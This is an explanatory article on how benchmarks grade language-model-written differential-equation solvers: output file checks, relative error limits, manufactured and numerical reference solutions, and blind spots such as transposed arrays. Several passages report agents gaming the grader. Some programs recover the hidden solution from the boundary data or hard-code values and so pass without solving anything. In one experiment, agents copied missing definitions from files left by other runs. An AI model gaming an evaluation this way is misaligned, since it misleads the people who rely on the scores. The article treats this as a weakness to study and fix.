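# Grading AI-written scientific solvers by their outputs: file checks, sandboxed runs and pass thresholds

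## What the evaluator sees and what it has to judge

Language models now write solvers, which are programs that compute approximate numerical solutions to the differential equations of physics and engineering. Most benchmarks grade these solvers by black-box evaluation, which means judging a program only by what it returns and how it runs, without anyone reading the code. The evaluator, itself a program, runs the submission in isolation, checks its output files, measures how far the returned numbers are from a hidden set of correct ones, and times the run.

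*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 645 such tasks, documents several grading events step by step. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was given a convection–diffusion equation, which describes how heat or a dissolved dye spreads while a current carries it along. The model wrote a program in a single attempt, with no chance to run it first. When the evaluator ran the program, it finished in 2.08 seconds, within the limit of 31.2 seconds, and produced a well-formed file of 10,000 values, one for each point of a 100 by 100 grid. The evaluator then compared those values with a hidden reference solution. The relative error was 0.000992, above the limit of 0.000902, so the program failed. On another task, a wave-type equation on a disc, the same model's program had an error of 0.0000000065 and passed.

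The failed answer was within 0.1% of the true value. Whether it was fair to fail it depends on where numerical errors come from and how fast they shrink.

### Equations, meshes and error

A partial differential equation, or PDE, relates the rates at which a quantity changes in several directions at once, usually in space and time. Take the temperature u of a flat metal plate. Heat flows from hot to cold, so a spot that is cooler than its surroundings warms up. The heat equation puts this in symbols:

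∂u/∂t = κ(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²) + f

The left side is the rate at which the temperature at a point rises. The bracket measures how far that temperature is below the average around the point, κ is how readily the metal spreads heat, and f is any heating from within. Determining the temperature also requires the starting temperatures (the initial condition) and a rule for the edges (the boundary conditions), such as keeping them at fixed temperatures. Once the plate's temperature stops changing, the left side is zero and the equation becomes Poisson's equation, which is common in these benchmarks.

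A few simple plates have a formula for u, but such formulas exist only for highly restricted classes of equations, as Li, Marwah and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodePDE*. For the rest, people approximate u numerically. They cover the plate with a finite set of points or patches, called the mesh, and replace the PDE with ordinary algebra for the values there, a step called discretisation. The simplest version, the finite difference method, uses a square grid. In a settled plate with no internal heating, each interior temperature on the grid is set equal to the average of its four neighbours. A 9 by 9 grid with fixed edges has 49 unknown temperatures and 49 equations, which a computer solves together. A 129 by 129 grid has 16,129 of each.

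The finite element method instead divides the plate into small patches, often triangles, and assumes that the temperature varies simply across each one, for example linearly or quadratically. The solver computes patch temperatures that together satisfy the equation on average over each small neighbourhood, whereas finite differences apply the equation at individual points. Triangles fit around holes and along curved edges much better than a square grid does. Each task in *PDEAgent-Bench* specifies one of three finite element libraries: DOLFINx or Firedrake, which programmers use from Python, or deal.II, which they use from C++.

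Even a perfect solution of the algebra differs from the true solution of the PDE. That gap is the discretisation error. The engineer Christopher Roy, in *Verification*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that it is often the largest numerical error, ahead of rounding and of stopping an iterative procedure early. On a fine enough mesh it shrinks as a power of the mesh spacing h:

error ≈ C · h^q

The exponent q is the order of convergence. Halving the spacing divides the error by about 2^q, which is four for a second-order method and eight for a third-order one. Anyone who knows the true solution can calculate q from two runs as ln(coarse error / fine error) / ln(r), where r is the ratio of the coarse spacing to the fine spacing. For example, if halving the spacing reduces the error from 0.016 to 0.004, then q = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2.

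Roy does this for a heated plate at around 400 kelvin. He starts from a formula for the temperature, called a manufactured solution, and works out the heat source and edge values that make it exactly right. He then solves the problem on meshes ranging from 9 by 9 to 129 by 129 points. The measured order approaches two as the mesh gets finer, as theory predicts for the method, and Roy takes this as evidence that the code has no mistakes in the features the test exercises. A method that was exactly second-order throughout would cut the error 256-fold from the coarsest mesh to the finest.

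By the same arithmetic, the failed convection–diffusion program probably used a sound method on a mesh that was slightly too coarse. Its mesh was 64 by 64. If its error was shrinking at even first order, the slowest rate one would normally expect, a mesh twice as fine would have reduced the error to about 0.0005, well within the limit, and the program had 29 seconds left. The error may also have had another cause, such as an iteration that stopped too soon. The verdict can't be used to tell a coarse mesh from a more basic mistake, because a program that solved the wrong equation would have failed in the same way.

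### One number for the distance

To reduce thousands of differences to one number, evaluators mostly use the relative L2 error. It is the root-sum-square difference between submission and reference, divided by the root-sum-square size of the reference:

e = √Σ(uᵢ − rᵢ)² / √Σrᵢ²

Suppose the reference temperatures at three points are (1, 2, 2) and a solver returns (1.01, 2.00, 1.98). The differences are 0.01, 0 and −0.02. Their squares add up to 0.0005, whose square root is about 0.0224. The squares of the reference temperatures add up to 9, whose square root is 3. The relative L2 error is therefore 0.0224 / 3, or about 0.75%.

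Dividing the error by the size of the reference lets problems on different scales share one kind of limit. An average error in plain units would need separate limits for temperatures and displacements, which is the main reason *PDEAgent-Bench* gives for its choice. The formula also works unchanged when each point has several values, such as the components of a velocity. It fails only when the reference is zero everywhere, in which case the benchmark uses the undivided error.

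Relative error still depends on where the temperature scale puts zero. An error of 4 degrees across a plate at 400 kelvin is 1%, but it becomes 3% if the same temperatures are written in Celsius, at about 127 degrees. The formula also combines all the points into one number, which can hide a large error at a single point. On a grid of 10,000 points where every correct value is 1, a submission that is off by 0.01 everywhere has a relative error of 0.01. A submission that is perfect except at one point, where it returns 2, gets the same score, even though the difference would matter to an engineer worried about hot spots.

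### Three questions that look alike

Simulation practitioners distinguish verification from validation when they assess a result. Verification checks whether the program is "solving the equations right", in the words of the *Verification and Validation* pages of MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Validation checks whether the equations describe the world. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) bases verification on known solutions and validation on experimental data. Engineers often use the two words interchangeably, as one participant remarked in a discussion hosted by NAFEMS, an engineering-simulation association.

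If someone enters the κ of aluminium for a steel plate, a correct solver will return the correct temperatures for an aluminium plate, and every verification test will pass. Only comparing the results with temperatures measured on the real plate will expose the mistake.

A black-box grader tests only whether a solver's values for one problem are close enough to a reference. A match is some evidence for verification, because a badly wrong solver seldom gets within a tenth of a percent by luck. It is weaker evidence than Roy's test provides, because the grader checks one run on one mesh and doesn't check that the error falls at the proper rate as the mesh is refined. A match provides no evidence for validation.

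A correct program's output may not match the reference, and a wrong program's output may match it. Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, found a task whose printed source term had the wrong sign. Programs that solved the equation as stated returned the negative of the exact solution, which gives a relative L2 error of 2, so the evaluator failed them. The paper also describes an earlier finite element study in which a program replaced the model for a thin sheet (plane stress) with the one for a thick block (plane strain). Its plotted result was indistinguishable from the reference, and only a comparison of the two programs' code revealed the switch. A numerical error limit might have caught it, since two curves can overlap on a plot and still differ by a percent, but no limit could catch a wrong program whose numbers agree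 with the reference.

### Why the usual software tests fit badly

Programmers normally check code with unit tests, which run a function on a fixed input and compare the result with an answer written in advance. This suits a sorting routine because a list of distinct numbers has only one sorted order. But if ten competent engineers calculate the temperature at the centre of a plate, their answers will differ around the fourth digit because they chose different meshes and methods. A test for exact equality would reject at least nine of these answers, even though all ten may be good enough.

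The obvious fix is to accept any answer within a tolerance, but someone then has to choose the tolerance and verify the stored answer, and both are difficult. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes an audit of SciCode, a benchmark of research-level scientific programming. The auditors found 192 defects that could make the tests reject correct solutions, including wrong reference outputs and faulty tolerances. The defects were spread over 58 of the 64 problems in the corrected release.

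Knowing that a program runs doesn't help much either. Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues (2025) stress in *SciML Agents* that code can execute without error and still give a scientifically invalid result because its numerical method is unsuitable. For the plate, the simplest time-stepping scheme computes each new temperature directly from the old ones, and on a square grid it is stable only while the time step stays below h²/(4κ). Above that limit, small errors grow at every step until the temperatures are meaningless, but the program may still write its file and exit normally. An error that is harder to notice might be treating the edges as insulated when the task holds them at fixed temperatures. The output would look smooth and plausible, but it would be the solution to a different problem.

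### Why evaluators leave the code unread

Running a program proves little, but reading its code instead is hard, first because there are so many programs to read. The single-attempt experiments in *PDEAgent-Bench* produced 11,744 programs from eight systems. At ten minutes each, a human reader would need almost 2,000 hours, and every new model would add more programs to read.

Reading code can also be unreliable. Linghu and Wang gave two experts 90 programs with especially tangled data flow and asked whether each had really solved its equation. The experts disagreed on 47 and agreed that 42 had not. When Linghu and Wang reran the programs on altered problems, all 42 were genuine solvers. The experts agreed 96% of the time on a more ordinary sample, but a grader that relied on their readings of these hardest cases would have failed dozens of genuine solvers.

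Outputs are easier to compare than source code. A C++ program and a Python program may look very different, but both can output temperatures on the same evaluation grid, the fixed set of points where every submission must give its solution. One formula can then score both. The agent can choose its own mesh, method and settings, so an approach that the benchmark's designers did not anticipate can still earn full marks.

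Graders that inspect a solver's method give up some of that neutrality. One of the datasets that Gaonkar and colleagues built contains equations that appear stiff, meaning they seem to need a cautious class of methods that takes more computation, but turn out to be easy after some algebra. An answer counts as right only if the model picks the class that takes less computation. This is a fair test of insight, but it would be too strict as a test of solving, because the more cautious methods would usually have given accurate answers too.

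If the evaluator does not read the code, a match with the reference does not show how the program reached its output. An agent that can find the right values without solving the problem will therefore pass.

Most of the procedure is an evaluation in three stages. The evaluator first checks that the program runs and that its files meet the output contract, which specifies names, shapes and grid. It then compares the relative L2 error with an accuracy threshold, and finally the running time with a runtime threshold. In *PDEAgent-Bench*, both thresholds are hidden and vary from task to task. A program must clear all three stages to pass, and one that fails the first earns no credit for accuracy.

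### From general code to graded solvers

This way of grading grew out of tests for ordinary software. HumanEval and MBPP, both from 2021, set short programming problems and scored them with unit tests. SWE-bench (2023) used repairs to real software projects, scored with the projects' test suites. SciCode added research-level scientific programming in 2024. PDE benchmarks developed separately. PDEBench (2022) supplied data for neural networks that predict solutions directly, so there was no solver code to grade. In May 2025 Li and colleagues combined the two approaches by treating PDE solving as a code-writing task. They had 16 language models write solvers for five families of equations, then measured error against reference solutions, running time, and whether the answers converged as the grid became finer. In September Gaonkar and colleagues released 1,000 problems on ordinary differential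 equations, which involve a single variable such as time, and scored them with the same relative L2 formula. *PDEAgent-Bench* followed in May 2026 with its staged pass-or-fail grading. In November Linghu and Wang released PDEViBench, which has 290 tasks and similar checks on output, error and runtime. The researchers then trace every passing program back to the computation that produced its answer.

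## Specifying the task and checking the returned files

The output contract specifies in advance where to find a submission's numbers and which point each one belongs to. The evaluator needs this information to compare them with another set of numbers. In *PDEAgent-Bench*, each task has one record that contains both the problem statement and the output contract. The agent receives part of this record, including the contract, and the rest stays with the evaluator.

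### What the agent receives

The agent's part is a structured block called `case_spec`. Its fields are easiest to follow in a real task, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a wave-type equation on a disc.

| Field | Contents | In the disc task |
|---|---|---|
| `pde` | Type of equation, coefficients, source term, time span if any | Helmholtz equation, −Δu − k²u = f, with k = 8 |
| `domain` | Shape and dimensions | Circle of radius 0.4 centred at (0.5, 0.5) |
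| `bc` | Boundary conditions | A formula for u along the edge |
| `ic` | Initial condition | None, because nothing changes with time |
| `eval_grid` | Number of points each way, the box they cover, masking | 100 by 100 points over the unit square, masked outside the circle |
| `output` | File format and the quantity to return | A NumPy archive with one value per point |

Δu is the sum of the second derivatives, the bracketed term in the heat equation. A Dirichlet condition fixes the value of u along the edge. Other tasks prescribe the slope at the edge, a mixture of slope and value, or a periodic condition, under which the solution continues from one side of the square to the opposite side.

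The prompt contains this structured block, a short summary in English, the general form of the equation, instructions for the output files and a guide to the finite element library's current commands. The designers treat the block as the authoritative statement of the task.

The record does not specify which mesh the agent should use. The disc program used a mesh of triangles with sides of at most about 0.008, independent of the 100 by 100 grid, and then evaluated its solution at each grid point.

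### What stays hidden

The evaluator withholds the reference solution, any formula behind it, the numerical settings used for the reference and the calibration baseline, and the limits on error and runtime. An agent that had the formula could simply return its values, and one that had the baseline's mesh and tolerances could copy them instead of choosing its own. The secrecy is incomplete because the boundary formula in the disc task is also the exact solution everywhere inside the disc.

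The case for hiding the limits is weaker. The convection–diffusion program described earlier narrowly missed its error limit with most of its time unused, and the model could not have known that a slightly finer mesh was worth the time. An engineer usually knows how accurate an answer has to be. *AutoPDE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave its agent both limits from the start, on a similarly named set of 191 tasks. The system runs quick trial solves and refines the mesh when the measured error is too high. A pass in that setting shows that the agent can meet a stated specification, but a pass under hidden limits also depends on guessing how much accuracy is enough, so pass rates from the two settings are not comparable, even for the same equations.

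*PDEAgent-Bench* discloses a little more in a separate experiment that allows three attempts. If a program fails on accuracy, the feedback may include its relative error, but never the limit.

### What the program leaves behind

A Python submission must define a function `solve(case_spec)`, which takes the record and returns nothing. The evaluator calls the function in an isolated working directory, where it must write two files. For a C++ submission, the evaluator compiles the program, passes it the record as a file and collects the same kind of output. The agent has already read the record that the program receives, so a program with hard-coded numbers can pass as easily as one that reads them from its input.

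The main file, `solution.npz`, is a NumPy archive of named arrays. For a 2D problem with one value per point, it must contain an array `u` of shape (ny, nx) and the coordinates `x` and `y`. The first index of `u` selects the y position and the second selects the x position. 3D problems add a z index in front. For a velocity or displacement, the file may need one array per component, such as `u_x` and `u_y`, or a single derived quantity such as the speed.

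The other file, `meta.json`, gives the runtime and a status. It may also list the mesh size, the number of unknowns or the iteration counts. The benchmark uses these extras for diagnostics, and they don't affect the verdict unless the file is too malformed for the evaluator to validate the submission. The evaluator measures the runtime itself.

C++ programs that use deal.II may write `solution_grid.bin` instead, so they don't have to depend on Python's file format. This file contains only 64-bit numbers, row by row, and the evaluator converts it to the standard archive. A 100 by 100 grid takes 80,000 bytes. The file doesn't store names, coordinates or shape, so an 80 by 100 array and a 100 by 80 array produce files of the same length.

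### The checks in order

Once the program has run, the evaluator's checks amount to this procedure:

1. Both required files exist.
2. The archive contains every required array under the right name.
3. Each array has the prescribed shape, which is (ny, nx) for a flat problem with one value per point.
4. The entries have the right data type.
5. A vector-valued answer includes every component that the task requests, in the requested order.
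6. Every value inside the domain is a finite number.
7. Points outside the domain follow the task's masking rule, which normally means NaN ("not a number"), a special value that marks an entry as empty.

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven digits, which is enough even for the benchmark's tightest error limit of one part in a million. Checking the data type is therefore more useful for catching integers, text or complex numbers than for ensuring precision.

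The last two checks are harder to satisfy, because they meet at the edge of the domain. The disc covers about half of the unit square, so about half of the 10,000 entries should be NaN. A mesh of straight-sided triangles leaves thin gaps along the edge of the disc, and a grid point in one of these gaps is in the domain but in no triangle. A program that looks up such a point may find no triangle and write NaN, which fails the whole submission.

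The sliver is about h²/(8R) wide for triangle sides of length h on a circle of radius R. With sides of 0.008, it is at most 0.00002 wide. Assuming the grid includes the edges of the square, the nearest grid points in the disc task lie about 0.0002 inside the circle, so Gemini's program would not lose them. Sides of 0.05 would leave gaps of up to 0.0008 and could lose those points.

The designers are less strict about entries outside the domain, which "may" be NaN. The error formula ignores these entries, so a stray number there may not affect the score. Linghu and Wang's PDEViBench is stricter and requires the pattern of NaNs to match the reference exactly. This tests whether the program used the right domain, but every verdict then depends on the evaluator also having the right domain. In their main experiment, all 100 runs on the masked tasks failed this check because the references were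 built on domains that differed from the stated ones.

A relaxed rule can miss a real mistake, as another of the published tasks shows. It sets the Helmholtz equation with k = 15 on a square with a circular hole in the middle, and its hidden solution is sin(πx) sin(πy). That formula satisfies the equation inside the hole too, and it is zero along the outer edge, as the task requires. A program that ignored the hole and solved the equation on the full square would therefore approach the right values at every graded point. An exact mask check would catch the mistake unless the program blanked out the hole when writing the file. A safer design would use a solution that can't continue smoothly into the hole, such as the logarithm of the distance from the hole's centre.

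### Why the evaluator does not resample

In *PDEAgent-Bench*, a program fails immediately if it returns an array of the wrong shape, such as 50 by 50 when the task asks for 100 by 100. The evaluator does not fill in the missing points by interpolation, which would estimate each value from its neighbours.

The designers state this rule without arguing for it, but a short calculation supports it. The convection–diffusion task has the exact solution sin(2πx) sin(2πy). If a program returned exact values on a 50 by 50 grid and the evaluator interpolated them linearly to 100 by 100, the interpolation alone would cause a relative error of about 0.0029, three times the task's limit. A smoother interpolation formula would reduce this error, but the verdict would then depend partly on which formula the evaluator chose. The solver is better suited to this step because a finite element solution already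 has a definite value at every point of every triangle.

Checking the shape of the returned array can fail a correct solver over a counting mistake. A mesh with 100 cells along each side has 101 corner points along each side, so a program that writes out its corner values returns a 101 by 101 array. If the check expects 100 by 100, the program fails however accurate those values are. A colleague would fix this in a minute, but a model given a single attempt can't correct it.

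When the model is allowed three attempts, it receives the error message and a checklist that mentions array shapes and file names. The designers say this feedback repairs output-format problems, among other faults, but they don't report how many there were. In a separate experiment, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a program skeleton that already sampled the grid and wrote the files, along with other routine library code. Its pass rate rose by two to four percentage points, depending on the library, so file handling was probably a small part of the model's difficulty. However, the gain is a net figure, because the skeleton made results worse on some kinds of equation.

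### A mistake that the shape check misses

The four tasks that the paper works through in detail all use square grids with the same range in both directions, and each requested field stays the same when x and y are swapped. A program can therefore write its array with the axes swapped and still pass. The following calculation uses only formulas printed in the paper, but does not itself appear there.

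Number the grid points so that the entry in row j and column i belongs to the point (xᵢ, yⱼ). The contract asks for U, and a program that confuses its axes writes V:

U[j, i] = u(xᵢ, yⱼ)

V[j, i] = u(xⱼ, yᵢ)

V is the transpose of U. If nx = ny, both have the same shape, so V passes the shape check. If both axes also cover the same range, then xⱼ = yⱼ and xᵢ = yᵢ, so V[j, i] = u(yⱼ, xᵢ). If u(a, b) = u(b, a) everywhere as well, then V[j, i] = u(xᵢ, yⱼ) = U[j, i], so V is identical to the correct array, U.

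The evaluator can't use the relative L2 error to detect a transposed submission, even though a numerical solution is only approximately symmetric. The array of reference values equals its own transpose, so transposing the submission rearranges the differences between the two arrays without changing their sizes, and the error stays exactly the same.

Writing the rows in reverse order, so that y runs from top to bottom, is a similar slip. Two of the four tasks would catch it.

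| Task | Field to return | Axes swapped | y reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | exp(−(x−0.5)² − (y−0.5)²) | No change | No change |
| Convection–diffusion | sin(2πx) sin(2πy) | No change | Every sign flips, relative error 2 |
| Elastic quarter disc | √(sin²πx sin²πy + cos²πx cos²πy) | No change | NaNs land inside the domain |
| Square with hole | sin(πx) sin(πy) | No change | No change |

Four tasks out of 645 are too few to show how common the weakness is in the benchmark, but agents do make the mistake. Linghu and Wang found eight programs that had passed with transposed output, all on tasks whose data were symmetric in x and y. The programs' errors rose from below 0.00005 to between 0.27 and 1.1 when the researchers reran them on asymmetric data. All eight came from a group of 76 passing programs written with a pared-down coding guide. The researchers reran only the 26 they could not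 classify by tracing the code, so the group may have contained more such programs.

Symmetric tests also hide faults unrelated to file formats. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) describes a program that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for the vibration of solid structures. The program worked on a cube aligned with the axes, the only case the model had tested, but failed on a distorted mesh.

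To catch transposed output, a task should use a grid with unequal sides and a field that changes when x and y are swapped. If the task asks for 100 points in x and 80 in y, the contract requires shape (80, 100), and a transposed array of shape (100, 80) fails at once. The field must also be asymmetric because a program could exchange x and y in the source term and still return an array of the right shape. For example, sin(πx) sin(2πy) has one hump in x and two in y, so swapping x and y gives a relative error of √2, or about 1.41, far above any limit in the benchmark. Raw binary files have no shape to check, but unequal sides still help because the evaluator would split transposed data into rows of the wrong length, and the scrambled field would fail on accuracy.

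The designers do not say whether the evaluator compares the returned coordinates with the prescribed grid. This comparison would reveal a program that had computed accurate values at slightly wrong points, but it would not reveal swapped axes on a square grid, because `x` and `y` contain the same numbers.

### When the task statement is unclear

A program could use the wrong points by misreading the grid. The published records give the number of points and the box they cover, but not whether the outermost points lie on the edges. Most programmers would assume they do, which puts 100 points 1/99 apart. Someone used to methods that store one value per cell might instead place the points at the centres of 100 equal cells, 1/100 apart. In the convection–diffusion task, a perfect solution at the cell centres would have a relative error of about 0.028, roughly thirty times the limit. Unless the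 evaluator compared coordinates, it would record this as poor numerical accuracy.

The same task contains a contradiction. Its domain type is `periodic_square`, but it specifies Dirichlet boundary conditions with the formula sin(2πx) sin(2πy), and a periodic square has no boundary where values could be fixed. The record format has a separate field for periodic conditions, but the published excerpt doesn't use it. The authority of the structured block doesn't resolve the contradiction, because both instructions are inside the block.

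The two readings are close here because the intended solution is both periodic and zero on all four edges. But the equation involves only rates of change of u, so adding a constant to a periodic solution gives another periodic solution, while the Dirichlet version has only one solution. A program that took "periodic" literally would have to pick the constant itself. Setting the average to zero would give the right answer, but an offset of 0.00045 would alone reach the error limit. The published summary of the program that failed this task omits the boundary condition it imposed, so such an offset is one possible cause of its error.

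Other tasks can't be solved as written. In one experiment, Linghu and Wang accidentally left out the definition of the source terms for a family of coupled equations. Agents submitted eleven programs. For seven of them, the agents made up their own source terms, and the results missed the reference by between 38% and 118%. For the four that passed, the agents had taken the definition from programs written in other runs, so a pass on these tasks measured access to old files.

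An agent that misreads a task is unlikely to notice the mistake by testing its own work. Hamdi and colleagues specify their tasks more explicitly than most, giving each a function signature and a detailed description that can cover array dimensions, the numbering of the unknowns and when the function should raise an error. The model Kimi K3 still misinterpreted a material parameter in a task about metal that hardens as it deforms, and it used the same misinterpretation to work out the expected results for its own tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks. In 71 of the 249 failed agent submissions that the researchers examined, the program and the agent's own checks shared an error or an unvalidated assumption.

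An automatic check of the equations runs into the same difficulty. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined input files that language models wrote for MOOSE, a simulation framework. Depending on the model, between 41% and 60% of the files that ran encoded a different problem from the one in an expert's reference. The researchers built a verifier that extracts the equation from the input file and compares it with the intended one. When a model's own reading of the request supplied the intended equation, the verifier's feedback could carry mistakes in that reading into the code, and it helped less than asking the model to check itself. As the researchers corrected the readings, the feedback came to help more than self-checking.

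A benchmark's designers could find many of these problems by having someone solve each task using only the visible part and comparing the answer with the reference. The pre-release checks in *PDEAgent-Bench* test each record's format and consistency and rerun the designers' reference and baseline programs. Those programs use hidden settings, so a successful run doesn't show that the visible statement is clear or complete.

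### A whole field or a few quantities

Surface Evolver Bench, which the research organisation Epoch AI tracks on its site, avoids grids, axes and masks by comparing a few physical quantities instead of a whole field. In each of its 16 tasks, the agent writes an input file for a program that models liquid surfaces shaped by surface tension. The evaluator checks the file, runs the simulation and compares quantities such as volume, area and energy with a reference, within tolerances. Two good simulations may divide the same drop into different triangles, but its volume will be nearly the same in both. The benchmark also gives more credit for partial success. A file that runs but gives the wrong energy still earns some credit, although the task counts as passed only if every check succeeds.

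Different fields can share the same few summary numbers. For example, swapping x and y in the field sin(πx) sin(2πy) leaves its average, maximum and total energy unchanged, so a check on those three would pass the transposed answer, even though a point-by-point comparison gives an error of 1.41.

However, a single well-chosen quantity can show an error that barely changes an average over the field. If the correct value is 1 at all 10,000 points and the solver returns 2 at one of them, the relative L2 error is only 0.01, but the maximum doubles.

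The elastic quarter disc falls between the two approaches. It requires the distance the material moves at each point but not the direction, so displacements of the right size that all pointed the wrong way would still match. Requiring the two components separately would catch this error. A contract could also require both the field and the few numbers an engineer would act on, such as the peak temperature or the total heat flowing through an edge, each with its own tolerance.

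## Building the hidden reference solution

The evaluator needs correct values to compare the answer with, whether the contract requires a whole field or a single peak temperature. For 536 of its 645 tasks, *PDEAgent-Bench* starts from a chosen solution and derives a problem to match, so the reference is exact apart from rounding. The other 109 tasks have no known formula for the solution, so their references come from a high-resolution numerical solver and have some error of their own.

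### Choosing the answer first

Engineers call the first approach the method of manufactured solutions. The task on a square with a circular hole shows how it works. Its equation is the Helmholtz equation with k = 15:

−Δu − k²u = f

Suppose the designer wants the solution to be

u = sin(πx) sin(πy)

Differentiating sin(πx) twice gives −π² sin(πx), and the same happens with y, so each of the two second derivatives of u equals −π²u. Their sum is

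Δu = −2π²u

Putting this into the equation gives the source term:

f = 2π²u − k²u = (2π² − k²) sin(πx) sin(πy)

Since 2π² is about 19.74 and k² is 225, f is about −205.26 sin(πx) sin(πy).

The boundary data come from evaluating u along the edges. On the outer square u is zero, because sin 0 and sin π are both zero. The hole has radius 0.2 and its centre is at (0.5, 0.5), so at angle θ around its rim

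u = cos(0.2π cos θ) cos(0.2π sin θ)

which stays between 0.809 and 0.815. The agent receives the equation, the source term and the boundary data. The evaluator keeps u, calculates it at each point of the 100 by 100 grid and leaves out the points in the hole. In a problem that changes with time, the initial condition is simply u at time zero. An agent can also run this algebra backwards and recover u from the data, which lets some programs pass without solving anything.

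The task must have only one solution, which the method doesn't guarantee. For example, on the full square with u = 0 on the edges and k² = 2π² (k ≈ 4.44), the source term is zero, so u, 2u and a field of zeros all solve the problem. A program that returned zeros would be correct, but its relative error against u would be 1. This happens only at isolated values of k, where the square resonates. A designer can check whether the discretised equations are close to having more than one solution.

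For less convenient equations the algebra grows quickly. If heat flows through a plate whose conductivity a varies from place to place, the settled temperature obeys −∇·(a∇u) = f, where the left side is the net heat flowing out of each point. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, used the same u with a = 1 + ½ cos(2πx) cos(2πy). Carrying out the derivatives gives

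f = 2π²a sin(πx) sin(πy) + π²[sin(2πx) cos(2πy) cos(πx) sin(πy) + cos(2πx) sin(2πy) sin(πx) cos(πy)]

Designers usually leave such work to symbolic algebra software, because one wrong sign gives a different problem.

### What the method was for

The method comes from code verification, the search for mistakes in a solver program. Roy writes in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* that Roache and Steinberg first proposed combining it with grid refinement. *Exact solutions* (Roy, 2013), a chapter in his textbook with William Oberkampf, covers the use of exact solutions in code verification.

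Roache (2001), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, distinguishes verifying a code, where the error can be evaluated against a known solution, from verifying a calculation, where there is no known solution and the error can only be estimated. The two kinds of reference in *PDEAgent-Bench* differ in the same way.

The original procedure is more demanding than a benchmark's version because it ends with the convergence test described earlier for the heated plate. Roy ranks four ways of judging a code, from least to most rigorous: an expert's opinion of the output, the size of the error, whether the error shrinks with refinement, and whether it shrinks at the right rate. Comparing one submission with a reference is the second method, measuring the size of the error.

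A benchmark's manufactured solution should also keep the problem difficult, because the benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent can handle difficult problems. For code verification, Roache writes that a manufactured solution "need not be realistic" because the exercise is purely mathematical, which is reasonable when the aim is to find a bug. In a benchmark, a smooth formula can remove the difficulty. For example, waves governed by the Helmholtz equation with k = 15 have a wavelength of 2π/15, or about 0.42, and much of the skill in solving for them lies in choosing a mesh fine enough to resolve them. The solution sin(πx) sin(πy) has no such waves, only a single broad hump across the square.

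It also departs from Roy's advice that no term should dominate the others, since the k² term is about eleven times as large as the Δu term. A harder choice would be u = sin(9x + 12y). Because 9² + 12² = 225, the two terms cancel, f is zero everywhere, and the solver has to compute short waves from the boundary values alone. *PDEAgent-Bench* acknowledges that manufactured problems may not reflect the complexity of industrial ones.

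### Numerical references

The 109 tasks without a formula cover ten of the eleven equation families in *PDEAgent-Bench*. Stokes flow, the slow flow of a thick fluid, has 19 of these tasks, more than any other family.

For each one the designers solved the problem at three levels of refinement. The coarsest run, u₀, is also the calibration baseline, which later sets the task's limits. The middle run is u₁, and the finest, u₂, is the reference. Writing ‖v‖ for the root-sum-square size of a field v over the grid, they calculated two gaps:

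g01 = ‖u₀ − u₁‖ / ‖u₁‖

g12 = ‖u₁ − u₂‖ / ‖u₂‖

They then applied two filters. They discarded a task if its baseline differed from its reference by 5% or more, and they discarded it if g12 was not smaller than g01. The tasks that remained had these gaps:

| | Median | 75th percentile | 95th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g01 | 0.00049 | 0.00078 | 0.0072 | 0.019 |
| g12 | 0.00011 | 0.00029 | 0.0046 | 0.0086 |
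| g12 / g01 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Neither gap is the error of the reference, which nobody can measure without the true solution. It can be estimated if convergence is geometric, meaning that each further refinement would shrink the gap by the same factor ρ. The changes still to come after u₂ would then be ρ·g12, ρ²·g12 and so on, and together they would add up to

remaining error ≈ g12 (ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = g12 · ρ / (1 − ρ)

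With the median values this is 0.00011 × 0.22 / 0.78, or about 0.00003. The two medians may come from different tasks, so this is a rough figure for a typical reference. If one task had both the largest g12 and the largest ratio, its reference would be off by about 0.7%.

The assumption of a constant factor can fail. If the finest run also uses higher-order elements, as some of these references do, there is no reason to expect the next gap to shrink by the same factor as the last. The assumption can also fail on an L-shaped plate, where the temperature gradient is usually infinite at the inward corner. Theory predicts that halving the spacing of a uniform mesh will eventually reduce the error only to about 0.40 times its previous value, however high the order of the elements. On coarse meshes, the error from the rest of the plate can hide this and make the total error shrink faster, so the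 formula would underestimate the remaining error.

The second filter is weak in theory, because it would pass a task with a ratio of 0.95 even though the estimated remaining error would be 19 times g12. No surviving task comes close to that in the published figures, so the designers could tighten the filter to 0.5 without losing any tasks.

### Converging to the wrong answer

Both filters compare runs of the designers' own solvers at different resolutions, so they can show that the runs converge, but not that they converge to the solution of the stated equation.

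Suppose that the reference program has the wrong sign on the k² term and solves −Δu + k²u = f. On a full square, with zero edges and the manufactured source from above, it would converge to

(2π² − 225) / (2π² + 225) · sin(πx) sin(πy) ≈ −0.84 sin(πx) sin(πy)

With a second-order method, the gaps would shrink by a factor of four each time the mesh spacing was halved, and the task would pass both filters once the meshes were reasonably fine. But the reference would have the wrong sign and a relative error of 1.84.

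A manufactured solution exposes this mistake at once, so a designer can use one to test the reference program before running it on problems whose solutions have no formula. Cai and colleagues did this for the example solvers they used to train a language model to write its own. For the uneven plate, the error fell from 0.00112 on a 16 by 16 grid to 0.0000175 on a 128 by 128 grid, an observed order of 2.00. They also ran grid refinement tests without a known solution and compared some results with published data. They say the manufactured tests catch sign errors that refinement alone cannot.

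The test covers only problems that resemble the manufactured one. Cai and colleagues tested the plate solver with a smoothly varying conductivity, but their tasks include checkerboard patterns, where the conductivity jumps from one square to the next. A method that is second-order for smooth materials may be less accurate across a jump.

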